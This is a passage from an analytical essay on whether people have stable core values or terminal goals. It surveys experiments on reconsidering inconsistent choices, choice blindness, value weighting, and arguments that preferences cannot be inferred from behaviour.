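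Still, people's belief that they are constant may help make them so. A former volunteer who thinks of herself as an activist has a reason to go to the next meeting even when she is tired and doubts it will achieve much. There she sees friends who expect her to come to the following one too.

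## Experiments that ask people to reconsider

People's impressions of their own constancy are weak evidence of a stable core, but researchers can also show people where their answers conflict and see which ones they keep. A famous case dates from 1952, when the economist Maurice Allais put two hypothetical choices to the statistician Leonard Savage at a conference in Paris. In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), Savage set out choices of this kind as lotteries with 100 numbered tickets:

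| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First choice, safer option | $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| First choice, riskier option | $0 | $2.5 million | $500,000 |
| Second choice, safer option | $500,000 | $500,000 | $0 |
| Second choice, riskier option | $0 | $2.5 million | $0 |

Savage at first preferred the safer option in the first choice and the riskier one in the second. But within each choice, tickets 12 to 100 pay the same whichever option he takes, and the other eleven tickets pay the same in both choices. If he scores options by their expected V, the safer option's lead over the riskier one is both times

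0.11 × V($500,000) − 0.10 × V($2.5 million) − 0.01 × V($0).

This number can't be positive in one choice and negative in the other. Savage had broken a rule called independence, under which the parts that two options share should not affect the choice between them. On reflection, he switched to the safer option in the second choice and wrote that he had corrected an error. Allais thought the original answers were reasonable.

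Savage's change of mind suggests a defence of the idea that people have stable core values. Perhaps a person's real standard is the one she keeps after seeing her inconsistencies, and her unstable choices are mistakes she would gladly correct.

Baron and Leshner define a value as a standard that a person endorses on reflection, so someone who learns that she has broken one may regret what she did and keep the value. But they also say that values are constructed, as concepts are, in the sense that they result from thought. This leaves it unclear whether people who reflect find an existing standard or make a new one.

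In an American survey, 89% of respondents supported free speech for all, whatever their views, but only 29% would let groups like the Nazis and the Ku Klux Klan appear on public television. A respondent who noticed the tension could accept the broadcast, limit her principle, or decide that free speech had never included a right to television time. Whichever she did, she might feel that she was only spelling out what she had always believed.

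### Changing the choice or dropping the rule

Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, tested Savage's idea on 110 people, mostly students. Participants saw six rules of rational choice and decided, for each one, whether to let it determine a later choice between lotteries or to make that choice themselves. On average, about 85% accepted a rule. Only about 10% accepted rules with the opposite effect, such as one that would select C over A for someone who prefers A to B and B to C.

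Participants then chose among lotteries that Nielsen and Rehbeck had selected because people often break the rules when choosing between them. Participants broke rules they had accepted 30% of the time and rules they had not accepted 24% of the time, a difference that could be due to chance. Finally, participants saw each rule they had accepted and broken next to the choices that broke it. They could change their choices, drop the rule, do both or do neither. The table leaves out a few mixed responses.

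| Rule | Changed choices to fit | Dropped the rule | Left the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the same way every time | 79% | 0% | 13% |
| If you pick A from A, B and C, pick A over B | 78% | 2% | 19% |
| If you prefer A to B and B to C, pick A over C | 66% | 5% | 17% |
| Don't switch if the part that two lotteries share changes (branch independence) | 55% | 0% | 41% |
| Don't switch if both lotteries gain the same extra part (independence) | 34% | 16% | 47% |
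| Take the lottery with the better chance of beating any given sum (dominance) | 29% | 21% | 49% |
| All 468 conflicts | 47% | 13% | 37% |

When participants resolved a conflict by either dropping the rule or changing their choices, but not both, they kept the rule 79% of the time. They kept the opposite rules 36% of the time, so a general readiness to obey rules can't explain the whole result. Nielsen and Rehbeck conclude that about half of the violations were mistakes by the participants' own standards.

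The conflicts that people left alone are harder to interpret. Some participants may have been tired, since the share of conflicts left alone rose from 31% at the first opportunity for a given rule to 40% at the last, although this could be chance. In another version, where participants had to pay $1 to make a choice themselves, the share rose from 33% to 65%. Other participants may have accepted a rule in general but wanted an exception in that case.

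Even if people corrected every violation, we would learn little about what they value. A miser and a philanthropist can both follow all six rules, one by always choosing what brings in the most money and the other by always choosing what does the most good. The rules require a person's choices to be consistent, as if a single V had produced them, but they don't determine what V contains. The experiment supports the claim that many people want their choices between lotteries to be consistent, which is much weaker than the claim that they have core values beneath those choices.

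In *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020) gave people more time and more chances to reconsider. They asked 596 Cornell students to make hypothetical choices about investing for retirement, and described the same investments in several ways. If a student chose differently under two descriptions, the researchers showed her both answers and asked whether it made sense for them to be the same or different. She could then change either answer, both or neither. About half of all the prompts showed students pairs of answers that already agreed, so that a prompt alone didn't signal a mistake.

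Of these students, 237 repeated the procedure two to four weeks later. They revised 46.0% of the inconsistent pairs but only 1.9% of the consistent ones. Over the two sessions, inconsistencies between descriptions fell from 22.4% of the possible cases to 8.4%, and circular preferences fell from 38.1% to 5.3%. The students often violated invariance when they saw one description at a time, but most of them apparently wanted to make the same choice under each description.

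The one exception was a rule under which outcomes that might have happened, but didn't, should make no difference. Students followed it no more consistently at the end than at the start. They seem to have thought that such outcomes sometimes matter.

Benjamin and colleagues also estimated that random error in the choices fell by 70%, while the average attitude to risk did not clearly change. We would expect this if each student had a fixed attitude to risk and reflection reduced the error in her choices. But it would also happen if students picked one of their two conflicting answers and copied it across, with about as many moving towards caution as towards risk. The researchers tried to keep the prompts neutral, but they accept that showing someone an inconsistency may hint that she should remove it.

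### Mistakes and deliberate exceptions

There is only weak evidence that people regard breaking independence, the rule Savage and Allais argued about, as a mistake. Nielsen and Rehbeck ran a second experiment on this rule alone with 500 people online. Participants who had accepted independence changed their choices to fit it in 31% of conflicts, and those who had accepted the opposite rule changed theirs to fit that rule equally often.

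People who scored below average on a reasoning test were about twice as likely to change their choices to fit the independence rule as to drop the rule (36% against 17%). Those who scored above average did each about equally often. If people corrected their choices because they understood why the rule was sound, we might expect better reasoners to make more corrections. Some of the lower scorers may have relied on the rule because they found the lotteries difficult, as one participant said she had. Nielsen and Rehbeck caution that these correlations are hard to interpret.

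Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, reanalysed the original laboratory data. A few people who broke many rules had counted heavily in the pooled results, so the researchers compared people instead of single violations and looked at each rule separately. Participants were clearly more willing to correct their choices for a sensible rule than for its opposite in only two of the six cases: the rule about preferring A to B and B to C, and the rule about picking A from a larger set. The comparison was very weak for the rule about choosing the same way every time, because only 5% of participants had accepted its opposite.

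Bayle and colleagues then repeated the experiment online with 451 people, using only the rule about picking A from a larger set. The effect reappeared but was smaller. This was one of the rules with the best support, yet people corrected only 21% of their violations of it on average, compared with 7% for its opposite. About half of the participants had accepted the opposite rule, compared with 12% in the original laboratory study, so many of them may not have understood it.

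People may correct some violations more than others partly because some rules are harder to apply. Bayle and colleagues point out that independence, branch independence and dominance all involve combining lotteries, and a participant might agree with such a rule but fail to see that she has broken it. If so, her uncorrected choices show only that a few minutes of reflection were not enough to bring them into line with the rule, not that she rejects it.

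Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026), in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, suspected instead that people often have good reasons for breaking the rules. One of their choices was between these two lotteries, in which a single random draw decides what each would pay:

| Chance | 18% | 20% | 42% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First lottery | €0 | €30 | €9 | €0 |
| Second lottery | €9 | €9 | €0 | €30 |

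Both lotteries offer a 20% chance of €30, but the first has a 42% chance of €9 and the second only a 38% chance, so the first is better under the dominance rule. But in the last column, someone who took the first lottery gets nothing and knows that she could have had €30. If she wants to avoid this regret, she may prefer the second lottery. Her score for getting nothing then depends on what the other lottery would have paid, so she can't give each payment a fixed score.

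Herweg and colleagues tested four rules on 237 people in Bonn. They left out the opposite rules, whose presence might have made the sensible ones look better, and they let participants reconsider every choice, including those that broke no rule. A smaller share of people accepted the rules than in Nielsen and Rehbeck's American laboratory study. For example, 40% accepted branch independence, compared with 82% in the American study, and 68% accepted the rule about A, B and C, compared with 83%.

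Herweg and colleagues studied 948 combinations of a person and a rule. In about a quarter of them, the participant broke the rule and then reacted in a way that the researchers could classify clearly. About 30% of these violations were mistakes, meaning that the participant ended up accepting the rule and correcting her choices. In the other 70%, which the researchers call intentional, she rejected the rule and kept breaking it.

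Some of the violations classed as intentional may not have been. Participants had to press a button before they could change anything, so someone who had rejected a rule at the start and then lost interest would count as breaking it on purpose. Nielsen and Rehbeck, by contrast, offered a chance to revise only to people who had accepted a rule and broken it, which left out many of the people most likely to disagree with it. The share of violations that are mistakes depends a good deal on whom the researchers ask and which lotteries they use.

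### Hearing the argument against your choice

Savage came to accept independence through his own reasoning. In *Who Accepts Savage's Axiom?* (1974), Slovic and Tversky tested whether arguments would change people's choices. They asked 29 people to make hypothetical choices like the ones Allais had posed. Those who had broken independence then read an argument for following it, and those who had followed it read Allais's argument for breaking it. When the participants chose again, breaking independence was still the most common response.

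This result was fragile because the study had only 29 participants and no money at stake, but as Bayle and colleagues note, two much larger studies have since supported it. One of them used real payments and 147 participants, of whom 60 broke independence at first and 87 followed it. After reading the argument for the rule, 32 of the 60 switched to following it. After reading the argument against it, 33 of the 87 switched to breaking it. The share of participants who broke independence was about 41% both before and after the arguments.

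The arguments did change which violations people made. At the start, roughly equal numbers broke the rule in the direction Allais had defended and in the other direction, for which no well-known argument exists. By the end, 50 people broke it in Allais's direction and only 11 in the other. People seem to have given up violations they couldn't justify and kept, or adopted, those they had heard a reason for.

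This suggests that people respond to reasons, which a defender of core values might welcome. But the arguments supported opposite choices, and more than a third of each group moved towards the one they had just read. If people had a settled standard for such choices, most of them should have known which argument to reject.

### Values without reasons, and reasons for other people's views

Lotteries are unfamiliar, and people may never have had a standard for choosing between them, but they have had far longer to think about values such as honesty or equality. Even so, *Values as Truisms* (Maio and Olson, 1998) found that people changed their ratings of how important a value was after analysing their reasons for holding it. This suggests that many people hold values that they seldom question and can give few ready reasons for.

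Looking for reasons changed the ratings, which is a difficulty for the idea of a stable core. Someone who values honesty for its own sake may have no further reason to give, and that doesn't by itself count against honesty being a terminal value. But she should be able to search for reasons, find none and value honesty as much as before.

Baron and Leshner object to studies like this one because rating a value as a guiding principle doesn't measure how much of anything else a person would give up for it. A changed rating may therefore reflect only a new interpretation of the word. For example, a man might think of equal voting rights when he first rates equality, and of equal incomes after spending ten minutes looking for reasons. His rating could fall even though his views on voting rights and incomes haven't changed.

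Experiments on choice blindness, in which people fail to notice that someone has switched their answers, avoid part of this problem because they concern more specific statements. Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, asked 160 people how far they agreed with a series of moral statements, such as that governments should forbid large-scale surveillance of email. Two of the statements were on a slip of paper that covered versions with the opposite meaning. When participants turned the page, the slip stuck to the back of the form and exposed the reversed versions beside the original marks, so that someone who had strongly supported a ban now appeared to have strongly opposed it.

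The researchers then asked participants to explain their answers. Participants did not notice most of the reversals, and 69% missed at least one of the two. Many of them gave coherent arguments for the opposite of what they had marked a few minutes earlier.

Some of these people may have misread the altered statement or been too polite to object. A follow-up makes it less likely that this fully explains the result. In *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes* (2018), Strandberg and colleagues secretly reversed some answers that 140 people had given about political issues. Participants corrected only about half the reversals. When they rated the same issues again a week later, their views had shifted towards the false answers. The shift was considerably larger among those asked to give arguments for their supposed views. A second experiment with 232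 people produced the same results.

Here, thinking about reasons moved people further from their original answers. They presumably felt they were explaining a view they already held, much as Savage felt he was correcting an error. People's feeling that they have found their real position is therefore poor evidence that they held it before.

### Discovering a standard or creating one

The experiments with unpleasant sounds started groups from different arbitrary answers and checked whether they converged, as they should if people were discovering a value they already had. Researchers can test reflection the same way, and can also vary the order of the questions and arguments. If people's final answers depend on where they started or on the order, reflection has helped to create the standard they judge by.

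Suppose that one description of an investment leads 70% of one randomly chosen group to choose the safer option, and another leads 40% of a second group to do so. The researchers then show both groups both descriptions and let them reconsider. If 55% of each group end up choosing the safer option, the description they saw first had no lasting effect. If the figures are 68% and 42%, most people have kept their first answer. The groups in the sound experiments also stayed apart, but nobody had asked them to reflect.

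Convergence would not be conclusive, because a hint from the experimenter or a single persuasive argument could also lead both groups to the same answers. A good test would therefore vary the arguments as well as the starting points, and check whether people still gave the same answers some weeks later.

Several of these experiments do part of this, but none does all of it. Benjamin and colleagues came closest to testing whether reconsidered answers last, since they brought students back some weeks later. But every student saw every description, so we can't tell from their results whether someone who had started from a different description would have ended up with the same investments. Nielsen and Rehbeck randomized the order of their questions, which protects their averages from order effects, but we still can't tell whether a different order would have changed any one person's conclusions.

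In the experiment with 147 people, the two groups ended up close together. Of those who had followed independence at the start, 62% followed it at the end, compared with 53% of those who had broken it. This apparent convergence may be due to the design, because each group had read only the argument against its own first choice. If both groups had read the same argument, or both arguments in a random order, they might have ended up much further apart. Both groups also ended up divided, which we would hardly expect if everyone had discovered that the same rule was binding, though they might have discovered different standards.

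Choice blindness experiments provide the most direct test of how a starting answer affects later ones, because the researchers choose which answers to reverse. On political issues, people's views were still shifted towards the false answers a week later, and more so if they had argued for them. This supports the view that reconsidering creates preferences rather than revealing existing ones, at least for people who accepted the false answers. Those who corrected them may provide better evidence of core values, since they apparently had some standard, or at least a memory, that the altered answer contradicted.

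Reflection might work differently on values that have guided someone for decades. The politicians who ranked the same values forty years apart must have heard many good arguments against their priorities, in many different orders, and they largely kept those priorities. That is some evidence of a standard that doesn't depend on the last argument heard, but it doesn't show whether they discovered the standard in their twenties or created it then and defended it afterward.

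## Whether core values supply the goal a planner needs

Even people who have kept the same values for forty years, as many of the British politicians seem to have done, can't use them to score a plan until they give each value a weight. Suppose a woman must choose between a permanent civil service job and freelance work as a translator. She has long cared about both security and freedom, and she scores each job out of 10 on both.

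| | Security | Freedom | Total with equal weights | Total if freedom counts double |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: permanent post | 8 | 3 | 5.50 | 4.67 |
| B: self-employment | 4 | 6 | 5.00 | 5.33 |

If a friend asks only which job she prefers, she weights freedom and security equally and picks the permanent post. If he first asks how she would like to spend her days, she thinks of freedom, gives it twice the weight of security, and picks self-employment. With a weight of w on freedom and 1 − w on security, the permanent post scores 8 − 5w and self-employment scores 4 + 2w, so her choice changes once w passes 4/7, or about 0.57.

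She learned nothing about the jobs between the two conversations, and she still values security and freedom. The proposed defense is that core values like these are the lasting V behind unstable choices. But V has to rank the two jobs, and her values give a ranking only once they are weighted, so a defender must say which weights are hers.

If the weights in V are whichever ones she is using at the time, she has a new V in each conversation, and only the weak reading holds. She may well want both security and freedom for their own sake, in which case she has terminal goals. But those goals aren't enough to score her plans, because the score also depends on how much weight each goal gets, which the goals don't determine.

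A defender could reply that one set of weights is really hers and the other is a distortion. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) discusses an economic model of this kind by Bordalo, Gennaioli and Shleifer. In the model, a rational consumer gives each feature of a product a constant weight, while an ordinary consumer gives too much weight to the features on which a product stands out from the others on offer. An economist who sees enough of the ordinary consumer's choices can infer the constant weights.

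The model can recover true weights only because it assumes they exist. In an experiment that Infante and colleagues describe, students who had just received a coffee mug wanted a median of $7.12 to sell it back, while students who could choose between a mug and money valued it at $3.12. The difference in wording is a poor reason to double the price of a mug, but we can't infer from this whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 too low. Infante and colleagues contrast this with households that pay too much for energy because the tariffs are confusing. This is plainly a mistake, because the energy is the same and practically everyone would rather pay less.

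The woman's choice between two jobs is more like the mug example. Whether equal weights are neutral depends on the scales. If she had rated freedom out of 20, the jobs would have scored 6 and 12, and self-employment would have won with equal weights.

### Any behaviour fits some goal

Watching her for longer can't reveal the right weights, or some higher goal behind them, if behaviour is the only evidence. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved this in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, while studying whether an AI system could learn what people want by observing them.

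They describe a person by a reward R and a planner p. The reward is how good each action is for her in each situation, so it plays the part of V. The planner, which includes her reasoning and her biases, turns R into behaviour. An observer sees only her behaviour π, which is what she does in every situation, and looks for a pair such that p(R) = π. Any R will do, because he can pair it with a planner that ignores R and always produces π.

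The woman's two answers, for example, fit all of these descriptions:

| What she wants | How she plans |
|---|---|
| Security and freedom equally | Well, but talk about her days distorts her weights |
| Freedom twice as much as security | Well, but the plain question distorts her weights |
| As little security and freedom as possible | As badly as possible, with the same distortion as in the first row |
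| To give exactly the answers she gives | Perfectly |
| Nothing | By a fixed rule that links each question to an answer |

The third row is an example of a general trick. For any planner p, we can define a reversed planner −p that treats every reward as its opposite, so −p(R) = p(−R). If we also reverse the reward, the two changes cancel out, and −p(−R) = p(R) = π. A rational person who wants something therefore behaves exactly like an anti-rational person who wants the opposite.

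More observation wouldn't help, because the proof already assumes that the observer knows what she would do in every situation. Asking her what she wants wouldn't settle the question either, because her reply is also behaviour that the observer has to explain.

Preferring the simplest explanation gives little reason to reject the third, fourth or fifth row. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the pair. Running a sensible pair gives her behaviour, and a few more lines of code turn that behaviour into the fourth or fifth row. The programs for those rows can therefore never be much longer than the program for a sensible pair, and the third row adds only a couple of minus signs.

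A sensible explanation is probably longer than those in the fourth and fifth rows, because it must also specify how strongly each bias affects her in each situation. Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this last step but do not prove it. Their result also assumes a reasonable programming language, since someone could design a language in which the sensible pair is the shortest.

Some higher-level goal fits a person's shifting choices, but some goal also fits the movements of a weathervane, so the fit is no evidence that the person has the goal.

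This doesn't mean that people have no goals. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people constantly judge what others want, and often agree, so they must share some assumptions that didn't come from observation alone. One might be that people seldom do the exact opposite of what would serve them, which would rule out the third row. Another might be that a goal can't merely list a person's choices, which would rule out the fourth. But the first two rows both describe an ordinary person who is a little too easily influenced. A defender has to choose between them, and the assumptions that rule out the absurd explanations don't help with that choice.

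### A perfect reasoner inside

Many economists would choose between the first two rows by asking what the woman would do if she reasoned perfectly. Cass Sunstein and Richard Thaler, for example, call a decision bad if the person would not have made it with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive abilities and complete self-control. Infante and colleagues object that this treats each person as a rational agent inside a faulty psychological shell. Psychologists can explain the shell, but nobody explains how the agent inside forms consistent preferences.

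Their test case is Joe, who takes cake or fruit in a cafeteria depending on which is at the front of the counter. They then imagine SuperReasoner, who has Joe's feelings but not his limits of intelligence, memory or willpower. SuperReasoner knows exactly what the fruit would do for his health and how much he would enjoy the cake. He may still not know how much enjoyment a given gain in health is worth, because there may be no such fact to work out. If there isn't, he will feel drawn to whatever is at the front, as Joe does, and he breaks no rule of reasoning by taking it.

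Perfect reasoning would help the woman in a similarly limited way. She would know more exactly how secure and how free each job would leave her, but her choice depended on w.

The idea of an inner agent is easy to criticize, but one can defend true preferences without it. Thoma (2026), in *The precision fallacy*, describes a more plausible version, in which a person's true preferences are the ones she would have if she were rational, given everything she already wants. These preferences need not already exist in her mind. She also has a good reason to make her preferences consistent, since inconsistent ones could lead her to accept a series of trades that together lose her money (a money pump).

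Thoma accepts all of this for the sake of argument, but objects that even if rationality requires the woman to settle on one value of w, many different values would make her consistent. At 0.5 she always takes the permanent post, and at 0.67 she always works for herself. If nothing she already wants favours one figure over the other, she has no true preference between the jobs until she settles on a value. It is therefore a fallacy to conclude that because she ought to have precise preferences, there must already be a precise answer about what is best for her. Thoma only conjectures that people are often in this position, but the highway safety experiment, in which the weights depended partly on how people were asked, is what we would expect if they were.

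Indifference doesn't seem to explain the woman's choices. If V gave both jobs the same score, she could take either without inconsistency. But if the civil service then offered her one more day of holiday a year, she would have to prefer the permanent post, whichever question her friend asked. People who are torn between two careers usually stay torn after an offer like that.

It is also possible that a person's values have no common scale. Walasek and Brown (2023) propose that people can compare options only by particular "covering values", which may depend on their goals or their state at the time. Each value could then rank the options, but nobody could add up the scores. Thoma's example of three flats at the same rent shows what can go wrong:

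| Flat | Size | Commute | Nature |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | small | medium | close |
| D | medium | short | far |
| E | large | long | medium distance |

Flat D beats C on size and commute, E beats D on size and nature, and C beats E on commute and nature. Someone who prefers the flat with more advantages will therefore have circular preferences, as would three voters who each ranked the flats on one of these attributes and decided by majority.

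Arrow's impossibility theorem extends the problem from majority voting to other methods. No method of combining rankings of three or more options can always produce a consistent ranking and meet a few basic standards of fairness, unless one voter decides everything. Walasek and Brown conclude that without a universal scale of value, the theorem severely limits how rational an individual's decisions can be. A value that always came first would be the equivalent of that one voter, but few people seem to have one.

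### Rules and broad values as targets

Some core values seem to avoid the problem of weights because they are rules. A rule such as "never lie" can serve as a V that gives 1 to every plan without a lie and 0 to every plan with one. This works as a scoring standard, but it gives a person no reason to choose one plan without a lie over another. A day spent asleep scores 1, as does a day spent translating contracts honestly. If she chooses to translate, she must be scoring her plans by something else as well. Broad values such as "be a good person" have the same weakness.

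A rule can produce plans when it is at risk of being broken. A mother who will never let her children go hungry doesn't need to plan around that rule while the cupboard is full. If she loses her job, it may direct everything she does for months, from selling the car to moving in with her sister, and for that time may be close to her whole V. Once she finds work, she goes back to planning by other standards, so only the weak reading holds.

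Enough rules might narrow the choice to a single plan. Suppose a planner has about a million plans to choose from and each rule independently excludes half of them. Twenty rules would leave one plan on average, because 2²⁰ is about a million, but there is a roughly 37% chance that they would leave none. She would then need priorities or weights to decide which rule to break, and the rules were supposed to make those unnecessary.

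A person would run out of permitted plans less often than this, because real rules overlap and she can obey most prohibitions by doing nothing. But when doing nothing is the only plan left, her rules give her little to work toward.

### Stability without a fixed ranking

If people have no fixed V, something else must explain why they are as consistent as they are. In *The Mind is Flat*, the behavioural scientist Nick Chater argues that people have no inner store of beliefs and motives at all. A reader who explains why Anna Karenina jumped under the train can't be reporting her hidden motives, because a fictional character has none. Chater thinks people explain their own actions in the same way, by inventing plausible reasons on the spot. He argues that they stay fairly consistent because they work from precedent, like judges who decide each new case by reinterpreting earlier ones, and because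 they try to stay "in character".

On this view, the woman picks the permanent post because it resembles choices she has made before, and her friend's question about her days reminds her of different past choices. Precedent would also explain why the students who bid to hear unpleasant sounds stayed close to their first price, and why people argued for political answers they had never given.

However, Chater's claim that nobody has ever acted on an inner belief or desire goes well beyond this evidence. He allows that people draw on memory traces of their earlier thoughts, and forty years of those traces could keep someone's choices as steady as a value would. A defender might even say that her V is to stay in character. That goal is easier to test than most proposed higher goals, since an observer could compare her choices with her past. But each decision adds to the record, so her standard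 changes between thirty and sixty, and she can often find precedents in it for opposite choices.

Shard theory, which Quintin Pope and Alex Turner proposed in 2022, explains stability through learning. The essay *Shard theory* summarises their example of a baby who enjoys juice. The baby learns to grab the juice pouch and later to move around in search of it. Experiences like this leave a person with many "shards", learned influences on behaviour that become active in particular contexts. When several are active at once, each makes certain plans more likely, and the strongest combination determines which plan the person follows.

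This theory predicts that the weights will shift with the question. A conversation about how the woman spends her days activates whatever she has learned to enjoy about free time, and there is no truer value of w underneath. Her shards may still last for decades, so she could be stable in that the same contexts bring out the same responses.

*Shard theory* compares the theory with research on learning and finds that its emphasis on context fits some kinds of learning, such as conditioning, but that it leaves out top-down influences, which may make the learning of values less tied to particular contexts. For example, a man who has flown abroad every summer for thirty years, and enjoyed every holiday, may stop flying after reading one book about the climate. A general conclusion has changed his behaviour, even though everything he had learned from those holidays encouraged him to keep flying.

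A more sceptical view is that people only appear to have a general ability to plan, and that what we call planning is a collection of separate habits they learn from one another. A school-leaver compares universities because everyone around her is doing it, or because she wants to be the kind of person who goes to one. Over many generations, people copied the habits of those who succeeded, so these habits tend to serve long-term goals even if nobody who has them ever planned from such a goal.

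If this is right, the human counterexample fails, because people who can't plan in general can't show us what a general planner needs. But the view rests largely on introspection, which proved unreliable in several of the experiments described earlier. A method can also be general even if people learn it from others. Children learn long division at school and can then divide numbers that no teacher has shown them. Someone who has learned to list her options and ask what each would lead to can use the method to plan a wedding or a burglary. If people do learn to plan this way, they learn it separately from the ends they use it for, which counts against the strong reading.

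Bratman's theory of intentions comes closest to showing how a general planner could manage without fixed weights. People have limited time to think, so once they decide to do something, they work out how to do it, rule out options that would get in the way, and normally reconsider only if something important changes.

Suppose the woman accepts the permanent post. A week later, her friend asks how she would like to spend her days, and freedom again counts double. If she compared the jobs again, she would resign. But she has already started looking for a flat near the office, so she keeps the job and judges her next plans by how well they fit it. After ten years, an observer might conclude that her w had been below 0.57 all along, when in fact she had never settled it and had only stuck to the choice she made on the day of the plain question. Thoma allows for the same solution, in which a person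 settles arbitrarily on consistent preferences while her underlying desires stay as imprecise as before.

Sticking to decisions also weakens the argument that people need a consistent ranking to avoid becoming money pumps. Infante and colleagues describe someone who never exchanges what she has for anything else. Nobody can take her money through a series of swaps, yet no fixed ranking explains her behaviour, because if she could swap a mug for cash or cash for a mug, she would keep whichever she started with.

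A defender can point out that if the woman sticks to her decisions because constant reconsidering would waste her time, her steadiness is a means to some end. That is true, but her steadiness doesn't show what the end is. She would have less security and less freedom if she changed jobs every month, so it makes sense for her to be steady whatever weight she gives to each.

She also needs a way to tell when to reconsider. Suppose a publisher offers her freelance work that would raise self-employment from 6 to 9 on freedom. Self-employment would then beat the permanent post by 6.5 to 5.5 with equal weights, and by 7.33 to 4.67 if freedom counts double. Her rule could be to reopen a decision only when a new option wins under both sets of weights. This requires a range for w, not a single figure. According to Infante and colleagues, the economists Bernheim and Rangel propose a similar rule for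 governments. Under their rule, a government should respect a person's preference between two things if irrelevant features of the situation never change it, and accept that her other preferences are ambiguous.

### Values a person would endorse

The best defence of a single V bases it on the weights people would stand by, rather than the ones they happen to use. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt argued that people have desires about their own desires. For example, an addict may crave a drug and also want not to act on the craving. If he takes the drug, he acts on a desire he rejects. Similarly, the woman might learn that a chance question doubled the weight she gave to freedom, and then decide which weights she wants to act on.

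Frankfurt's idea works best for a desire that someone would rather not have, and helps less when she is glad to have both of the desires in conflict. The woman can wholeheartedly endorse both her love of security and her love of freedom without having any opinion about w. She could form a further desire about w, but then we can ask why she prefers one figure to another, and whether she endorses that reason too. Frankfurt answers that the questions end when a person commits herself without reservation and sees no point in asking more. People may really stop this way, but such a commitment looks more like one of Bratman's decisions than the discovery of a V that already existed.

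Infante and colleagues raise a similar doubt about Savage's change of mind. Savage's answers to Allais's two choices conflicted, so he asked himself whether he would swap a certain $500,000 for ten chances in eleven of winning $2.5 million. He felt that he would not, and he changed his other answers to match. This was a reasonable way to decide, but the new question only gave him a third inclination, which he chose to trust most. Another person could just as reasonably have trusted her liking for the riskier option in the second choice and changed her answer to the first.

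A more ambitious version of the defence starts with all of a person's habits, fears and likings, many of which are not yet goals. She has to interpret them when she plans. Someone who loves to win has to turn that into a desire for checkmate when she plays chess. Someone who is afraid of heights can treat the fear as a nuisance to overcome or as a good reason to live on the ground floor. On this view, everybody's terminal goal is to satisfy their own habits and desires as well as possible. A woman who loses her religion would keep this goal but look for meaning elsewhere.

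This is the best candidate for the strong reading, because the goal could last for life while almost everything in the collection changed. But "satisfy whatever you turn out to want" fits nearly any life. To predict what someone will do, we would need to know how she interprets her desires and weighs them against each other. The fear of heights shows that more than one interpretation can be reasonable, so the same collection could produce several different Vs. People also often act on a habit without considering the rest of the collection, so this goal controls their choices only part of the time.

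A defender could reply that V may refer to values a person has not yet worked out. Someone who has promised to follow the instructions in a sealed envelope can start planning before she opens it, for instance by saving money and keeping her diary clear. Similarly, the woman could score the jobs by the weights she would endorse after full reflection. If she thinks there is a 60% chance that she would settle on a w of 0.5 and a 40% chance that she would settle on 0.67, the permanent post is just ahead, by 5.17 to 5.13. It would fall behind if she put the chance of 0.67 above about 43%.

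The comparison with the envelope works only if the instructions are already inside. The experiments on reflection don't show that people who start from different answers would end up at the same one. If the woman could end up with either weight, she can influence which one. She would be more likely to settle on 0.67, for example, if she spent the summer with freelance friends. Whether she should do that depends partly on how much freedom matters, which is what she hoped to learn by reflecting.

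Some also argue that people's values have no fixed endpoint. One argument is that a change in someone's values is genuine if it could have gone another way. If only one outcome was possible, the adult's values may already have been latent in the child. But a boy who can't bear to see animals suffer might become a vegan, a vet or a farmer who takes great care over slaughter. If all three were open to him, his early horror of suffering did not already contain the values of any one of them.

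The defender can fairly reply that the vegan and the farmer may disagree only about facts, such as how much fear a cow feels before it dies. They could then share the same V and act differently because they believe different things about animals. To show that the boy's values were open, we would need to know that he could have reached different conclusions about animals while believing the same facts.

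People have limited minds and keep meeting situations that nobody has thought about, but this does not by itself show that they can't already have values that cover everything. A chess program can score positions that have never occurred before because its standard applies to general features, such as which pieces are left. A person's concern about suffering could extend to new situations in the same way.

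The argument is stronger when a new situation makes an old concept ambiguous. Before hospitals had ventilators, people who valued human life hardly ever had to decide whether a body with a beating heart and a dead brain was still alive. Two doctors might agree on every medical fact about such a patient and have the same respect for life, yet disagree about whether that respect required them to keep the ventilator on. Their earlier respect for life may not have favoured either answer, in which case each doctor made that value more definite by deciding.

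Some people may still settle on weights after long reflection and keep them for life, which would give them something close to a single V. But they would have got there partly by planning, since they had to find the time, choose what to read and decide whom to consult while their weights were still open. A defender could say that their V until then was to find out what they valued, just as Kate, the teenager in Schmidtz's example, at first aimed only to settle on a career. But that aim ended once achieved, so it was not the lasting V that the strong reading requires.
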